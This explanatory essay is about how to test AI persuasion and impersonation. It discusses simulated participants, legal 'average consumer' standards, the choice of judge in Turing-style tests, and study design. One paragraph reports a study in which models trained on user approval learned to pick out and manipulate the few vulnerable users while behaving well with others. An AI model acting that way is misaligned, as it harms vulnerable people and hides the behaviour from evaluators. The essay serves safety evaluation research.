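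Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries had seen one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Three models received the participants' profiles and predicted each person's beliefs, support for climate policies and environmental actions. Li and Ji checked how close the predictions were to each person's answers, and how well the models estimated the effect of each message, meaning the difference between people who had seen it and people who hadn't.

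The models were nearly as accurate on individual answers as ordinary regression models fitted to human data. Their average error on the effects of messages was about 9 percentage points, twice that of the regression models. That error is as large as the entire effect of a conversation with GPT-4o in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Across countries, realistic answers and accurate estimates of effects were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.10).

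Choosing the most realistic stand-in could make estimates of effects less accurate. When Li and Ji gave the models examples of answers from similar people, the models predicted individual answers better but estimated the effects less accurately in eight of nine comparisons. For environmental action, Claude's error rose from 8 points to 44.

Actions were the hardest to predict. People's climate beliefs correlated only weakly with their actions (0.11), but the correlation was much stronger in the models' predictions (0.39 or more for the GPT model). When the researchers reversed the arguments in some messages, the GPT model's predictions about beliefs generally moved in the right direction, but its predictions about actions followed no consistent pattern. A manipulation test that uses such a model in place of people could easily count a change of opinion as a willingness to hand over money.

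Li and Ji tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, which are small, older models. The best models of late 2026 may do better, but developers would need new experiments with human participants to show it, since realistic answers are not enough evidence.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, review a wider range of experiments. In one comparison with 156 published studies, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none. The models also tended to exaggerate the size of real effects. A developer who used such models as stand-ins for people would get many false alarms and few results of "no effect".

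Hullman and colleagues are more hopeful about combining stand-ins with people. Researchers run the same test on a small group of people and on their simulated counterparts, measure the error, and use it to correct a much larger simulation:

corrected effect = effect in the large simulation + (effect on people − effect on their stand-ins)

Suppose 10,000 simulated users move by 14 points on average. In a smaller test, 500 people move by 9 points and their simulated counterparts by 15. The corrected effect is 14 + (9 − 15) = 8 points. The large simulation makes this estimate more precise if the simulated users' errors are fairly regular. However, the estimate only applies to the kind of people in the smaller test. If those 500 were paid to finish the conversation, it describes the effect on people paid to finish, however many users are simulated.

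### The person the law has in mind

Courts had to decide whom to protect long before AI developers did. In 1998 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about a German egg box that advertised "six-grain" eggs, although the six grains made up only 60% of the hens' feed. The court told national judges to consider an average consumer who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which countries have applied since December 2007, uses the same standard.

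The directive says that the average consumer test is not a statistical one, and judges may decide without a survey what a reasonable person would have understood. If 30% of shoppers misread a label because they were in a hurry, a court could still find that the average consumer would have read it properly. The standard therefore assumes more care than many casual users take. The Court of Justice softened the standard a little in 2024 by accepting that cognitive biases may impair the average consumer's decisions.

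The directive has a different standard for groups that are particularly vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity. If a trader could foresee that a practice would affect only such a group, courts judge the practice by its effect on an average member of that group.

The EU AI Act adopts both standards. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to ensure people know when they are interacting with an AI, unless this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" in the circumstances. An AI that can pass for a person in text will rarely be obvious, so the exception should cover fewer systems as models improve. A clumsy chatbot could fall within the exception and still confuse somebody who is tired or has dementia. The Act's preamble says providers should take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system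 is also meant for them.

Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation. The ban applies only if a system materially distorts someone's behavior in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to cause it. A companion app that targets lonely teenagers fits this rule more easily than one that says goodbye a little too sadly to every user. Loneliness alone is not a listed vulnerability, but the article also bans purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques that cause significant harm, whoever the target is.

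California's bot law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Liability depends more on the operator's intentions than on the target. An operator can avoid it with a clear disclosure "reasonably designed" to inform people.

California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, contains a true reasonable-person test. An operator must display a notice if a reasonable person would be misled into believing that the chatbot is human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI whether or not a reasonable person would be misled, and by default it must give a reminder at least every three hours.

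| Rule | Assumed judge | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Average consumer, or average member of a vulnerable group | December 2007 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 (vulnerabilities) | Person made vulnerable by age, disability or situation | February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (notice of AI) | Reasonably well-informed and careful person | August 2026 |
| California bot law | No particular person; the operator's intent matters | July 2019 |
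| California companion chatbot law | Reasonable person, or a known minor | January 2026 |

The disclosure rules protect people mainly from impersonation. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, people who knew that an AI had written a message changed their minds about as much as people who didn't know. For persuasion and manipulation, the bans on exploiting people matter more than disclosure.

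### Four answers to the question of whom to assume

People who worry that weak tests make a machine look too good favor the strongest judges. Rahimov and colleagues want Turing tests with screened, motivated judges and enough time. Jones and Bergen argue that a machine with a win rate of 50% in a three-party test is indistinguishable from a person, a stronger conclusion than a two-party test allows. The case for using such judges in safety tests depends on inferring how weak judges would do from how strong judges did. If casual users are less suspicious than experts, probe less and have less skill, they can't be more likely than experts to catch an AI. So when experts catch only 10% of AIs, casual users should catch at most 10%.

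An AI that experts usually catch may still fool casual users. When experts catch 90% of AIs, the rate for casual users could be anywhere from 0% to 90%. Temtsin and colleagues' judges caught GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, but university markers failed to flag 94% of the exam answers by GPT-4, a closely related model. The tasks were different, so the gap isn't purely due to the judges. Still, a developer who had declared the model harmless because alert judges recognized it would have been badly wrong about the exams.

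Even for impersonation, the expert must have every advantage the casual user has, such as personal knowledge of the person the AI is imitating. The developer must also measure the expert's false alarms.

Turing's "average interrogator" and the EU's average consumer are versions of the typical user, although EU law assumes a careful consumer. Testing a representative group lets researchers estimate the total effect by multiplying the average effect by the number of users. But an average can hide serious harm to a few people. If an AI moves 2% of users by 40 points and nobody else, the average effect is 0.8 points, which most tests would miss.

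Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with the rest. The experiment shows that a model can learn to treat vulnerable users differently without anybody telling it to, but because the users were simulated, it can't show how many real people would have been manipulated.

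This is a strong reason to test with the most vulnerable user in mind. Natali Helberger and colleagues went further in a 2021 report for BEUC, the European consumer organization. They argued that nearly everyone can become vulnerable in digital markets, because companies can find out when and how each person is easiest to influence. On this view, a healthy, educated adult who has just lost a job may need as much protection as someone in a group traditionally considered vulnerable.

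An AI that cannot manipulate the most vulnerable people is probably safe for others too, at least when it uses the same approach. But this is hard to test, because ethics committees are rightly reluctant to let an AI manipulate people in a crisis, and ordinary samples contain very few such people. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations. If the same proportion held for people, Google's sample of 610 would have included about two. Even if none of the 421 people who talked with the chatbot had been seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 0.7% (roughly 3/421), or 7,000 per million users.

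We can also infer little about other people from a harmful result with vulnerable people. If developers removed every feature that could harm the most vulnerable user, they might take away something useful from millions of others. For example, a blunt answer to a medical question could frighten one person but save another's life.

The remaining option is to assume the person in a stated threat scenario. Google bases its warning level on particular contexts and says it derives its tests from specific threats. The EU code's mention of populations and decision-makers also suggests this approach. For a romance scam, the assumed judge might be a lonely person with savings who has heard no warning, can stop replying at any time and will exchange messages for weeks. For an attempt to influence a minister, the judge would be a busy, skeptical person with advisers who check facts. A test with one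 judge provides almost no evidence about the other, but each result has a clear meaning.

The weakness of this position is that somebody has to think of the scenario first. Thezvi considers it hopeless to defend only against moves one can describe in detail. He was writing mainly about AI systems that act on their own, but the objection also applies here, because few people in 2015 would have written a scenario about week-long relationships between chatbots and lonely users. Developers could also choose a scenario their model is sure to pass.

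The table shows what each choice allows a developer to conclude about impersonation.

| Assumed judge | If the AI fools this person | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest judge | Casual users would very probably be fooled too | Casual users may still be fooled |
| Typical user | Many users are at risk | A vulnerable minority may still be at risk |
| Most vulnerable user | That group is at risk, and others may not be | Others are probably safe from the same approach |
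| Person in a threat scenario | That threat is realistic | Other threats remain untested |

### Why the ordering breaks down for persuasion

For persuasion, there is no fixed order from the hardest person to the easiest. The psychologist William McGuire explained why in the 1960s. To change someone's mind, a message must get through to them, and they must then give in to it:

chance of persuasion = P(takes in the message) × P(gives in, once they have taken it in)

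Attentive, knowledgeable people take in more of an AI's arguments but are often less likely to give in to the ones they take in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert takes in 90% of the arguments and gives in to 10% of those, so each argument has a 9% chance of persuading them. A typical reader takes in 50% and gives in to 30% of those, for a 15% chance. A distracted person takes in 10% and gives in to 50% of those, for a 5% chance. The typical reader is the easiest to persuade and the distracted person the hardest, so an AI that persuades experts might have less effect on distracted people.

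This problem is most serious when an AI fills a conversation with facts, which is among the most persuasive methods in experiments. That method may work best on an alert participant who checks every argument.

People also differ in what they can be persuaded of. The same person may be impossible to persuade about abortion and easy to persuade about vitamins. The AI that asked people to sign petitions got most of its extra signatures from those who already agreed, so a test that recruited only skeptics would have missed most of its effect. In persuasion, "the strongest judge" and "the most vulnerable user" therefore have no clear meaning until researchers specify the subject and the action people are asked to take.

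DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings helped people keep false beliefs, so resisting persuasion is sometimes the wrong response. A fair test of alert judges therefore needs both true and false arguments, as in Liu and colleagues' quiz.

### Measuring both kinds of judge in one study

Researchers can compare casual users with adversarial judges without covert deception. They can ask participants to agree in advance that the study may withhold or misstate some information, without saying what, and explain everything afterwards. Salvi and colleagues recruited book buyers in roughly this way. According to Google DeepMind (2026), Akbulut and colleagues also debriefed their participants.

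Such a notice may make people suspicious. Researchers can measure this by giving half the participants a general notice and the other half a more specific one that mentions possible deception about chat partners. They should also let people withdraw their data after the debriefing. Some of Clark and Lewandowsky's viewers were still influenced by a video they knew was fake, so a debriefing may not undo all the effects of the deception. The safest approach is to have the AI argue for claims that would do no harm if people kept believing them.

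After participants consent, the study could randomly assign them to four groups. Half would talk with an AI and half with a person, and some in each half would hear that their partner might be an AI. The groups with human partners are needed to measure false alarms.

The sample size a study needs depends on the question. If 20% of warned participants and 2% of unwarned ones ask whether their partner is an AI, about 45 people per group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But if AI partners raise the rate among unwarned people only from 2% to 4%, researchers need about 1,140 per group. Many experiments could therefore detect the effect of a warning but are far too small to show whether unwarned people notice anything about the AI.

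Questions about suspicion should come late and start out vague. Researchers could first ask whether anything about the conversation stood out, then what the partner was like, and finally whether the participant had thought the partner might be an AI. Each question is a stronger hint than the last, so the answers show how much prompting people need before they mention suspicion. Recording each answer before showing the next question keeps later questions from influencing earlier answers.

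The unwarned participants can then become adversarial judges. The researchers tell them that some partners were AIs and let them continue the conversation for ten minutes and ask anything. This compares the same person in both roles. The order can't be reversed, because people can't forget a warning. These participants have also already spent time with their partner when they are warned, so the group that was warned at the beginning helps to separate the effect of suspicion from that of extra time.

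In persuasion studies, researchers can vary whether participants are free to leave the conversation. They could pay everyone for answering questions about their opinions before and after, but require only half to finish the conversation. They should include people who left in the average effect, since leaving is part of what they want to measure. A larger share of people will probably talk than in ordinary life, because participants have already agreed to join a study.

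Usage logs can show how large that difference is. Suppose 10% of unwarned participants ask whether their partner is an AI, compared with 1.5% of clients at the Indian helpline. The participants may be more alert than people usually are, although the setting could also explain some of the gap. A company could make a closer comparison by using an automated tool to count such questions in its own customer service chats, without showing anyone the conversations. The tool could also count how many people leave after the first message, and researchers could use both figures to adjust the experiment's results.
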